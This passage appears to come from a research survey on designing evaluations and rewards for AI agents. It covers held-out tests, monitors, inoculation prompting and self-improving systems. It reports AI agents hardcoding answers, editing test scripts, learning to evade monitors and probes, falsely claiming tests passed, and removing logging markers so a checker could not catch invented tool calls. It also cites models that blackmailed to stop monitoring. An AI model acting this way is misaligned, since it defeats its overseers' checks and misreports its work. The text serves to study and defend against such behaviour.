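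The Ladder suits a designer who needs to know which submission is best. Thresholdout is more useful for checking many different results against visible data. Both assume that the agent learns about the hidden data only through the replies, and neither helps if the visible and hidden data have the same flaw.

### Experiments with AI agents

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tried a stricter Ladder on research agents based on Claude Opus. The agents trained models on eight datasets, from census records to text, and learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. They did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores. The agents made at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, so the researchers could give 95% margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points for the five classification datasets.

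The agents that saw full scores didn't overfit either, so the study shows that short replies did little harm, but not that they were necessary. Agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score no matter what. They often trained on that data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen.

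Full scores alone can cause overfitting when the hidden set is very small. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from 32 of them. The agent saw how well each method worked for six models, but not for a seventh. Over 34 attempts, the average error for the six fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error for the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Bertran and colleagues' validation sets had at least 5,000 items, which probably explains much of the difference.

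*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that change themselves over many rounds and use the same test set to decide which changes to keep. Its gate for accepting changes, REUSE, tells the system only which change, if any, it accepted. REUSE counts the possible sequences of earlier decisions and requires stronger evidence as that number grows. In the experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. The table gives results for 30 runs with 2,000 test items.

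| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | Accepted changes that didn't help, all runs | Final gain in true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Same strict test in every round | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE avoided useless changes without losing accuracy. Applying the same strict test in every round also avoided them, so the experiment doesn't show that counting series of decisions was necessary. REUSE probably did better than the strict test because it is more lenient in the first few rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find. Keeping the highest score worked just as well for final accuracy. A designer would need REUSE more if each accepted change were expensive or risky.

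### A competition with public problems and public code

ORO runs an open competition for AI shopping agents on Bittensor, a network that pays contributors in cryptocurrency. The organisers' own account, Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*, reports that agents that didn't shop at all dominated the leaderboard within weeks. They matched each problem to a stored product number and scored over 90%. At first, entrants put the answers in their code as plain text. After the organisers began looking for this, some entrants disguised the product numbers with a simple cipher, and others planted keywords from the benchmark in their prompts.

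The organisers blocked known tricks, but entrants adapted faster than the organisers updated their checks. Because the problems and the agents' code were public, anyone could copy a working trick. The organisers also suspected they couldn't keep a secret for long, since the people who ran the evaluations might collude with entrants.

The organisers therefore split the competition into two stages. Agents first qualify on public problems, which lets entrants find ordinary bugs. Those that pass enter a race on new problems, and the result decides who gets paid. The new problems have to stay secret only until the race ends. The organisers also raise the qualifying threshold as the winners improve, and a language model reviews the agents' reasoning.

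According to Schilbe, agents that did well in qualifying also did well in the first three races, and the organisers caught and removed some agents that had stored answers. Schilbe gives no scores for either group, and the organisers introduced several defences at once, so we can't tell how much the hidden problems contributed. The account is better evidence of what entrants do when the answers are public.

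Under later rules, ORO withholds scores until the race ends. A new agent must also beat the top score by a margin that shrinks over time, according to ORO's guide for entrants. This margin resembles the Ladder's step, but it determines who gets paid rather than what entrants learn, so Blum and Hardt's guarantee doesn't apply.

The margin is still useful because a race can be short. Schilbe mentions 30 hidden problems. If each counts as a pass or a fail, the score of an agent that solves 55% of such problems on average has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so luck could easily decide which of two good agents wins.

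### What held-out tests cost

ORO planned a race every day, which would take almost 11,000 problems a year if each race used 30 new ones. Running agents on the tests is also expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes to save money by predicting from the start of a run whether the agent will succeed. Its predictions ranked 16 agents almost exactly as full runs did. But the predictor learns from the behaviour of earlier agents, so an agent that cheats in a new way might look successful.

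Testing candidates during a search leaves fewer resources for trying new ones. *RoboPhD* (2026) reports that GEPA, a method for improving AI systems by repeated changes and selection, could try only about seven candidates when it checked them on 200 examples. With 100 examples, it could try about 13, and its final test scores improved in all eight comparisons. A designer on a tight budget might therefore use a small set during the search and save a larger one for the final evaluation.

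Results from very small held-out sets are hard to interpret. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for improving agents. Its largest test suite had 81 visible cases and 19 held-out ones. After one round of changes, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones. The paper presents this as good evidence of real improvement, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases. The other held-out sets had four to eight cases, which by the paper's own account could reveal only gross failures.

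Hidden tests can also be wrong, as OpenAI found in its audits of SWE-bench, and secrecy makes mistakes harder to notice. A designer could let entrants challenge a failure, show them the test they failed, and then retire that test. Each challenge would use up a test, but losing an unfair test would do no harm.

Outsiders can't check a hidden test, so they have to trust that the organiser wrote it fairly and didn't show it to a favoured entrant. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the test file in advance, and the file itself afterwards, would let anyone confirm that the organiser hadn't changed the tests in between. It wouldn't show whether anyone had seen them early. An organiser who has to replace the tests anyway gives up little by publishing the old ones.

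## Combine several signals and decide what each may influence

A held-out test protects the bank's accuracy figure, but it measures only accuracy. The bank also wants a classifier that decides quickly, treats applicants under 25 properly and is easy for its engineers to maintain. The designer can add other signals, such as a speed test, a model that reviews the code or a log of edited files. An extra signal is worth having only if it detects something the others miss. The designer also has to decide what each signal may influence, because a signal that changes the reward affects the agent differently from one that only people see.

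### What happens to a quality that nobody scores

Economists first studied this problem in human workers. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that people with several tasks shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies their model to AI agents.

The agent has a fixed budget of effort, such as computing time, and divides it among several qualities of its work. It behaves as if it cared partly about the score and partly about what the designer really wants. Write λ for the share of its motivation that comes from the score. The agent then gives each quality the weight

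λ × (weight in the score) + (1 − λ) × (weight the designer gives it).

For a quality that nobody scores, the first term is zero.

Suppose the bank gives overall accuracy and the treatment of young applicants a weight of 1 each, but scores only accuracy, also with a weight of 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The agent does best by its own weights when one more unit of effort would be worth the same on either quality, which here means dividing effort in proportion to the squares of those weights.

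If half of the agent's motivation comes from the score, its weights are 1 and 0.5, and their squares are 1 and 0.25. The agent therefore splits 100 units of effort 80 to 20. The bank gets √80 + √20, or about 13.4, instead of the 14.1 it would get from an equal split.

| Share of motivation from the score | Effort on accuracy | Effort on young applicants | Loss of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
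| 0.1 | 55 | 45 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 23% |

A second signal helps even if its weight is wrong. Suppose the bank also scores the treatment of young applicants, but at half the weight it deserves. An agent that gets nine tenths of its motivation from the score would then split its effort 77 to 23, and the loss would fall from 23% to 4%.

### Is the distortion inevitable?

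Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They start from four assumptions that few people would deny: work has several qualities, the evaluation captures fewer dimensions than the work has, the agent responds to the evaluation, and effort is limited. In their formula for the agent's weights, they also make the stronger assumption that some qualities have no influence on the score.

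A scorer that judges the work as a whole might not fit that description. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score can steer the agent in only one direction, however complex the judge. That is true, but the designer's own valuation is also a single number. If a judge reported exactly √(effort on accuracy) + √(effort on young applicants), the agent would split its effort equally. Whether each quality affects the score by the right amount matters more than how many numbers the scorer reports. No real judge will get this exactly right, so some distortion is likely, but the theorem doesn't prove that every possible scorer causes distortion.

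Distortion can also be absent or harmless. Cleaning the loan data might improve both accuracy and the treatment of young applicants, so scoring one also rewards the other. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap reduces the distortion. An unscored quality may not be worth any effort, in which case the designer would neglect it too. The square-root example rules this out, because the first bit of effort on each quality is extremely productive. Finally, a distortion that causes a 0.1% loss may not be worth correcting.

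Wang and Huang's second theorem covers agents with many tools. Any two tools can interact, which gives 45 pairs for ten tools and 190 for 20. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. This is consistent with the larger gaps that SpecBench found in larger programs. But the theorem treats every interaction as a separate quality to check, whereas one end-to-end test can exercise many interactions at once, and a few interactions may matter far more than the rest.

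The model is most useful for deciding what to add. Wang and Huang suggest listing the qualities, estimating how much each matters and how strongly the score responds to it, and looking first at those where the two differ most. For the bank, that would be the treatment of young applicants, which matters a lot but has no effect on the score.

### Why independence matters more than number

Several signals can also help to detect cheating. Suppose that two checks each miss a share p of cheating runs, and that a run escapes only if both miss it. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that escapes is

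p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If two checks each miss 20% of cheating runs and their misses are independent, both miss 4% of those runs. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both checks miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. A designer who wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate the undetected cheating by a factor of three. If the correlation is 1, the second check adds nothing.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one implies the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

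9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when they all agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Their majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel.

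Some of these shared errors may not be real errors. People disagreed about many of the items, and judges that shared a reasonable minority view would count as making the same mistake. The correlation could therefore be lower for clear cases of cheating. A designer also can't easily replace the panel with its best member, because identifying that member requires a set of correct answers. Still, the results are a good reason to measure the correlation on known cases of cheating before paying for a third or fourth judge.

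Checks are more likely to be independent if they examine different evidence. A log of edited files, a hidden test and a model that reads the code could all fail, but probably for different reasons. But their false alarms add up. If either of two independent checks can flag a run, and each wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, together they will wrongly flag almost 10%. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the flagged runs, but less so if each flag reduces the reward.

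### What three kinds of check caught

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared checks of this kind on 154 hard programming contest problems. The agent worked in a folder with the problem, its solution, the test cases and the script that ran them, and could edit all four. The researchers secretly held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. They also recorded any change to the test files and had a language model judge each solution from the problem and the final code, without the tests. People then reviewed the cases that any of these methods flagged.

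With GPT-5 as the judge, Gabor and colleagues found one false alarm and no missed cheating when the agents Codex and Claude Code worked on the 145 problems with clear descriptions and fair tests. On the nine ambiguous problems, the judge raised two false alarms and missed two cases of cheating. Both misses involved an incorrect test case. The judge had no access to the tests, so code written to match that test case looked like an honest mistake.

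The hidden tests added little. Across three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, three were rough shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcuts, all by Claude Code, passed every visible and hidden test. In other cases, Claude Code hardcoded a few answers and still failed the visible tests, so comparing visible and hidden scores would not have revealed the hardcoding.

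The log of edited files revealed one reward hack, in which Gemini CLI removed the time limit from the test script, although its solution was correct. Gemini CLI also deleted the test script in five runs, but only after its solution had passed.

The judge's record is based on very few cases. The paper's rates imply that Codex and Claude Code cheated only about four times on the clear problems. The judge caught all four, but by the calculation used earlier for clean runs, its true miss rate could still be as high as 53%. People also reviewed few of the solutions that no method had flagged, so some cheating may have gone undetected.

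SpecBench's hidden tests revealed far more than EvilGenie's, probably because they combined features that its visible tests checked one at a time. EvilGenie drew its hidden cases at random from the same set as the visible ones, so code that passed one group would usually pass the other. SpecBench also counts every failure, whereas EvilGenie checks specifically for cheating.

Judging was also easier in EvilGenie because a contest solution is short enough to read in full. Gabor and colleagues note that ImpossibleBench's judges did substantially worse on the larger projects of SWE-bench. For a large program, a designer should therefore rely more on hidden tests that combine features, and use a judge to investigate suspicious results. Each check can leave gaps that another covers, as with the two protections that Atinafu and Cohen tested separately.

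### When the monitor becomes part of the reward

A monitor checks for cheating while an agent works or trains. If its verdict changes the reward, it becomes part of the rule that the agent optimises. A run that cheats undetected earns as much as an honest success, so training reinforces whatever helped it avoid detection. In earlier experiments, developers penalised models when a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. The penalties could fail to stop the cheating and teach the models to disguise their reasoning.

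In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined when this happens. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 992 programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests would check the solution. If the model's code defined its own run_tests, that function replaced the real tests. Nothing in the prompt suggested doing this, but the model learned to do it in all ten unmonitored training runs.

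Wong and colleagues then penalised the model whenever a monitor detected cheating. One monitor was a larger language model that read the code, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They adjusted both to flag about 5% of honest work in a validation set, and repeated each experiment with ten random orderings of the training data. Most runs still ended with more cheating than correct solutions.

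A simple calculation shows how little evasion this takes. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned another 3. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time and a flag costs 3 points. Honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time, so they earn on average

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Cheating always passes the tests, but the penalty cancels the gain unless the monitor misses it. If it misses a share m of cheating, the average reward is

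0.5 + 3m.

At first m is 0.1 and cheating earns only 0.8. Once the model learns to fool the monitor more than a quarter of the time, cheating earns more than honest work.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly reversing some correct verdicts, to separate the effect of a monitor's accuracy from the effect of the model learning to evade it. The model couldn't learn to exploit these errors because they had no pattern. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor will work once a model trains against it.

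The model learned to make its reward hacks look legitimate. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of reward hacks without a monitor and in 29% with the language-model judge. Printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. Both features correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so neither explains the evasion by itself.

With the probe, the model first used forms of cheating that the probe already misclassified. Later, its activations shifted so that the probe gave the same text lower scores. A probe trained on examples of this exploit suppressed the cheating, but in new training runs the activations still shifted as much as with the original probe. A designer who saw no cheating might not realise that the probe had become less reliable.

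### Keep some signals out of the reward

If a monitor has no effect on training, training does not directly teach the model to evade it. But the monitor may still lose accuracy if it resembles one that does affect training. In three of the runs that Wong and colleagues trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other language models not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. The margins of error are wide because there were only three runs, but the drop is clear for all three models. A designer who trains against a language-model judge should therefore keep a different kind of check out of training.

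The bank could include trusted accuracy, decision time and error rates by age group in the reward, because it can compute them outside the agent's reach. It could use a code reviewer and a log of edited files to exclude suspicious runs from training and alert an engineer. It could reserve a set of loans and a separate monitor for deciding whether to use the classifier. If the bank restarted training until that monitor reported nothing, it would again be selecting for runs that evade the monitor, though less strongly than if the monitor affected every reward.

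### Penalise, discard, repair or permit

A designer who detects cheating during training has several possible responses. They differ most in what happens to the cheating that nobody detects.

| Response | Effect of a detected cheat | Effect of an undetected cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the reward | The model learns to avoid detection, either by working honestly or by hiding the cheat | Training still reinforces it |
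| Discard the run | The model learns nothing from it | Training still reinforces it |
| Repair the scorer | That exploit stops paying | It stops paying too, if it used the same flaw |
| Tell the model that exploits are allowed | The model still learns to cheat, but with permission | The same |

Penalties deter cheating only if they are large and frequent enough. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, light or infrequent penalties did not affect whether the model learned to cheat. Stronger ones reduced cheating but made the model more likely to evade the probe. The harshest version set the penalty in proportion to the monitor's suspicion score, up to twice the reward for a correct answer, and in 40% of those runs the model ended up giving only wrong answers.

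Discarding flagged runs removed the incentive to change internal activations, because training gave the model no signal about which runs the probe had flagged. It didn't stop the model from finding cheats that the probe missed, and it didn't help with the language-model judge. Suppose the model cheats in eight of 16 attempts and the monitor catches six. The two missed cheats still earn full marks, so training makes their method more common.

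Easier problems also reduced cheating. With the hardest set, every unmonitored run learned to cheat, compared with 60% of runs with the easiest. In the calculation above, a higher success rate raises the expected reward for honest work, so the model has to fool the monitor more often before cheating becomes worthwhile.

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, discarded runs a probe flagged, and used a stronger model as the judge. In a medical chat task where the model could earn points by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, these changes cut cheating by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, using the stronger judge cut the rate of invented facts by 86 points, but discarding flagged runs cut it by only 9.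 These results come from one small model that didn't write out its reasoning, and from loopholes the researchers already knew about.

Repairing the scorer avoids the contest with the monitor, but someone has to find each flaw. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a large reinforcement learning project, describes 305 fixes to 114 sets of training tasks during one training run. The developers had audited the tasks beforehand, but found many faults only by reading what the model did. One public set of tasks revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another kept the reference solutions in its project history. Some fixes were for broken tasks, such as problems with no description, so not all 305 involved exploits.

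A repair also doesn't undo what the model has already learned, so the designer may have to return to an earlier checkpoint. Repair is still usually the best response to a known flaw. In Wu and Tang's experiments, models that never had write access cheated far less than models that lost reward for using it.

### Telling the model that exploits are allowed

The last response in the table, inoculation prompting, addresses a different danger. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to exploit coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. Some sabotaged safety research or reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from narrow to general misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

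MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced this wider misbehaviour by telling the model in its training prompt that exploiting the scorer was acceptable, then leaving that statement out after training. Their explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, so a model that cheats against instructions may start to behave badly in general. This is less likely if the model has permission to cheat. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method cut the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

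In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on programming problems with incorrect tests and described possible exploits in the prompt. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They were also more likely to deceive users, blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or frame a colleague. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same on tests for this behavior as models that had never learned to cheat. Patching the scorer worked as well, and also stopped the cheating.

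Evidence from other models is less clear. In experiments by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute, prompting models to hack led to the highest average rate of misbehaviour. The researchers agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to say much about inoculation.

The permission also seems to work only if it is in the training prompt itself. Jose and Stastny first trained some models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. These models spoke approvingly of hacking even when challenged, but after learning to cheat they misbehaved more than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. A model's stated view of a rule can therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change the model.

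Inoculation doesn't reliably prevent cheating after training either. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated on arithmetic puzzles almost every time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it. But in the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models cheated in 23% to 45% of cases, depending on the prompt, compared with about 50% for an uninoculated model under its training prompt.

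The misbehaviour can also return when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that told it to answer wrongly. When the same prompt appeared before unrelated questions, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had trained on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. In a different experiment, harmless prompts, such as one that called the model truth-seeking, had a similar effect. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem. These models learned by imitating examples. Reinforcement learning may leave less of the misbehaviour, since it trains a model on its own answers, which did less harm here. A designer who uses inoculation should still test the model with variations of the training prompt, because tests without it can miss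 the misbehaviour.

Users could also type the permission themselves. Africa and Holmes therefore replace the English sentence with a new, invented token. They train the model to associate the token with the bad behaviour, then remove it from the model's vocabulary. When given permission in English, a version of Qwen trained with an English prompt hardcoded its answers to 76% of programming problems. The version trained with the removed token did so on 30%, about the same as the original model. The method failed for flattery and harassment, and it hides the learned behaviour without deleting it.

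## Let agents propose changes to the rule without deciding on them

Some agents are built to edit code, including the code they run on. Scoring rules also have to change. Avalon-M1's developers made 305 fixes during one training run, and a test that every agent passes can no longer separate good agents from bad ones. An agent may notice such problems before people do, so its suggestions are useful. But if it can also approve a new rule, it can approve an easier one. Three recent systems for self-improving agents give the agents different amounts of control.

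### An agent that rewrites itself but not its benchmark

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system changes the code around a language model, such as its tools and working methods, but not the model itself. It repeats this loop:

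1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, then on more if the agent does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Low-scoring versions stay in the archive because a weak version can lead to a strong one later. The agents can't change the benchmark, the archive or how the system picks parents.

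After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A smaller gain on the full benchmark is expected when the winner is picked on only 50 tasks, but most of the improvement was real. The agent developed on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which was not used to select it.

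### A perfect score from deleted markers

The same system produced a clear case of reward hacking. When its context grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, although it hadn't run any. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds to see whether the system could fix this.

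To detect false claims, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it used a tool. If those markers appeared in text the model had written, the model must have been imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitations. If it avoided them all, it could earn up to one more for using real tools throughout.

One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the number of tool calls the model invented. Another reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two rounds of changes. It had replaced the markers the checker looked for with a different log format, although its instructions said to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the checker could no longer detect them.

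The agent couldn't see the checking functions while it modified itself. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of gaming more often when they left the functions visible, though they give no rates. Hiding the functions was not enough because the functions checked markers that came from code the agent could edit.

A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format", so the agent may have been tidying up rather than trying to cheat. Selection by score would favour the change either way. A safer design would record real tool calls in software outside the agent's code and compare that record with the tool calls reported in the model's output.

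### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed prompt to find the next improvement. People wrote that prompt for coding, and it works poorly for other tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes this part editable too. A hyperagent is one program with a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

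The hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory and method of self-improvement, but not the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also can't change how the system picks parents.

One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. Accuracy on held-out papers rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing human-built reviewer. The starting score was 0 because the first agent didn't put its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. When the researchers adapted the older system to this task by hand, it reached 0.59, but the difference from 0.71 was not statistically significant.

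Zhang and colleagues tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents. They took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robotics, stopped them from changing further, and had them build graders for olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds, the best graders had an accuracy of 0.63, compared with 0 for those built by the original meta agent. Transferring the meta agent without its task agent gave 0.62. This is good evidence that the meta agents had learned something general. But with 200 rounds, the full system reached 0.61 without transfer and 0.64 with it, so the main benefit of transfer may be speed.

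There is less evidence for making the selection process editable. Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the method for picking parents, starting from random choice. The average test score was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice throughout and 0.53 for the human-written method. With five runs of each, none of these differences was statistically significant.

The fixed evaluator also helped the agents notice their own mistakes. One hyperagent recorded in its memory file that its accuracy on paper review had fallen from 61% to 52% because a recent change made it accept 94% of papers. It then rewrote its prompt to fix the problem. If it had also been able to change how the system measured accuracy, the two figures would not have been comparable.

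### Letting the evaluators change too

A fixed evaluator can stop being useful as agents improve. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent wrote research papers and another reviewed them. When the reviewer never changed, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. That reviewer agreed with human decisions on only 78% of papers, so the perfect acceptance rate is poor evidence that the papers were good.

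Their system improves the reviewers along with the writers. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. The loop has four steps:

1. The system freezes one reviewer for a period and uses it to score every writer.
2. Meanwhile, it creates other reviewers and tests them on papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the period, the reviewer that best matches those human decisions takes over. If there is a tie, the old reviewer stays.
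4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer and scores old work again when it needs to.

Iacob and colleagues call the set of human decisions the anchor. The agents can rewrite the reviewers, but not the anchor or the software that runs the comparison.

The system ranks reviewers by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, which the true accuracy should exceed with 95% probability. A reviewer that is right about 9 of 10 papers gets an estimate of 0.64, while one that is right about 80 of 100 gets 0.73. A new reviewer therefore can't replace the current one after a few lucky answers. If each estimate is within 5 points of the reviewer's score on the whole anchor, a replacement can lower that score by at most 10 points. But every replacement uses the same anchor, so the anchor can become less reliable with repeated use, like any other held-out set.

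The deletion in step 4 also matters. In a run without it, scores from retired reviewers built up until the system stopped replacing reviewers.

Iacob and colleagues compared this system with a similar one whose evaluators stayed fixed:

| Task | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long coding tasks | 75.0% solved | 82.1% solved |
| Polyglot | 69.9% solved | 71.7% solved |
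| Research papers, judged by four AI reviewers | 21.8% accepted | 38.8% accepted |
| Olympiad proofs, judged by three AI graders | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 |

The coding gains are small (two of 28 tasks on DeepSWE and three of 166 on Polyglot), and each comes from a single search. The gain in accepted papers is much larger. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, but without that reviewer the rates would still be about 26% and 42%. No human experts judged the papers, though. The better proofs took about four times as much search, and without the new system's own grader, the advantage over the fixed system shrinks to a score of 4.03 against 3.60.

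The DeepSWE search also had a code reviewer, which judged each patch without seeing the tests. The system replaced this reviewer 11 times. For 337 patches, Iacob and colleagues could compare the last reviewer's verdict with an earlier one:

| | Earlier reviewers | Last reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failing patches accepted | 85% | 19% |
| Share of passing patches accepted | 89% | 47% |

The earlier reviewers could barely tell good patches from bad ones. The last one was better, but it rejected more than half of the good patches. The system produced its winning coder after the third replacement, when the reviewers still accepted nearly everything, so better reviewing probably doesn't explain that coder's success. Because most of the accepted code changes affected parts that the coder and reviewer shared, work on the reviewer may have helped the coder directly.

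The anchor also limits what this method can achieve. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that even a good anchor confines them to the judgments it contains. If people accepted some papers for bad reasons, a reviewer can gain by copying those reasons.

A reviewer from the fixed system accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this bias, the researchers gave the new system a second test, which rewarded reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both kinds, but its agreement with human decisions fell from 84% to 80%. The test also counts every accepted AI-written paper as a mistake, though some may have deserved acceptance.

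### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

All these systems use an automatic gate to decide which changes to keep. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can, for all possible programs, accept every real improvement and reject every other change.

The proof uses a very simple goal. A program is good if it prints 1, and bad if it prints anything else or never finishes. The present agent prints 0, so any program that prints 1 is an improvement. Suppose somebody has built a perfect gate, which always finishes and answers "accept" or "reject". A programmer could then write a candidate that does the following:

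1. Run the gate to find out whether it would accept this candidate.
2. If the gate would accept it, print 0.
3. If the gate would reject it, print 1.

If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate prints 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the candidate prints 1 and is a real improvement. The gate is wrong in both cases, so a perfect gate can't exist.

The candidate must give the gate a description of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computer science, guarantees that such a program exists, despite the apparent circularity. Moser and colleagues have published a computer-checkable version of the proof.

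The problem remains even if the search only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals. The list can contain one proposal that prints 0 if the search picks it and 1 otherwise, while all the others are useless. That proposal is an improvement only if the search doesn't pick it, so the search either chooses a bad proposal or misses the only improvement.

Moser and colleagues accept that their first result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. They add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate by predicting its decision. A real agent has simpler options. For example, a reward-seeking agent could work well when it expects a test and badly after the gate has accepted it.

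### Why randomness and secrecy don't repair the guarantee

The argument still applies if the gate flips coins, even though the candidate can't predict the gate's answer. Suppose that such a gate always finishes and is right at least two-thirds of the time about every candidate. If it flips three coins, an ordinary program could run it once for each of the eight possible sequences of heads and tails and take the majority answer, which would always be right. That program would be a perfect gate without any randomness, and no such gate exists. The same argument works for any number of coins.

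Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists, so the gate still can't be right about every program. Secrecy protects the gate only against agents that can't yet predict its decisions. Moser and colleagues point out that the construction fails if the candidates are produced without any information about the gate. That would rule out feedback from earlier decisions, which would severely restrict a system meant to learn from it.

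Giving the gate a memory doesn't help either. Its answers may change after each decision, but for every state of its memory, there is some candidate it would classify incorrectly.

### What limits on time and proposals restore

The guarantee holds again if the designer accepts a score that a computer can measure in a limited time. The designer limits the running time of each program, the number of proposals and the time spent producing each proposal. The gate runs the current agent and each candidate within these limits, then returns the first candidate that scores higher than the current agent.

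This gate always finishes. If any proposal has a higher measured score, the gate returns one that does, and otherwise it returns none of them. The contradictory candidate no longer causes trouble, because it would have to run the whole gate, which takes longer than any single candidate is allowed, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

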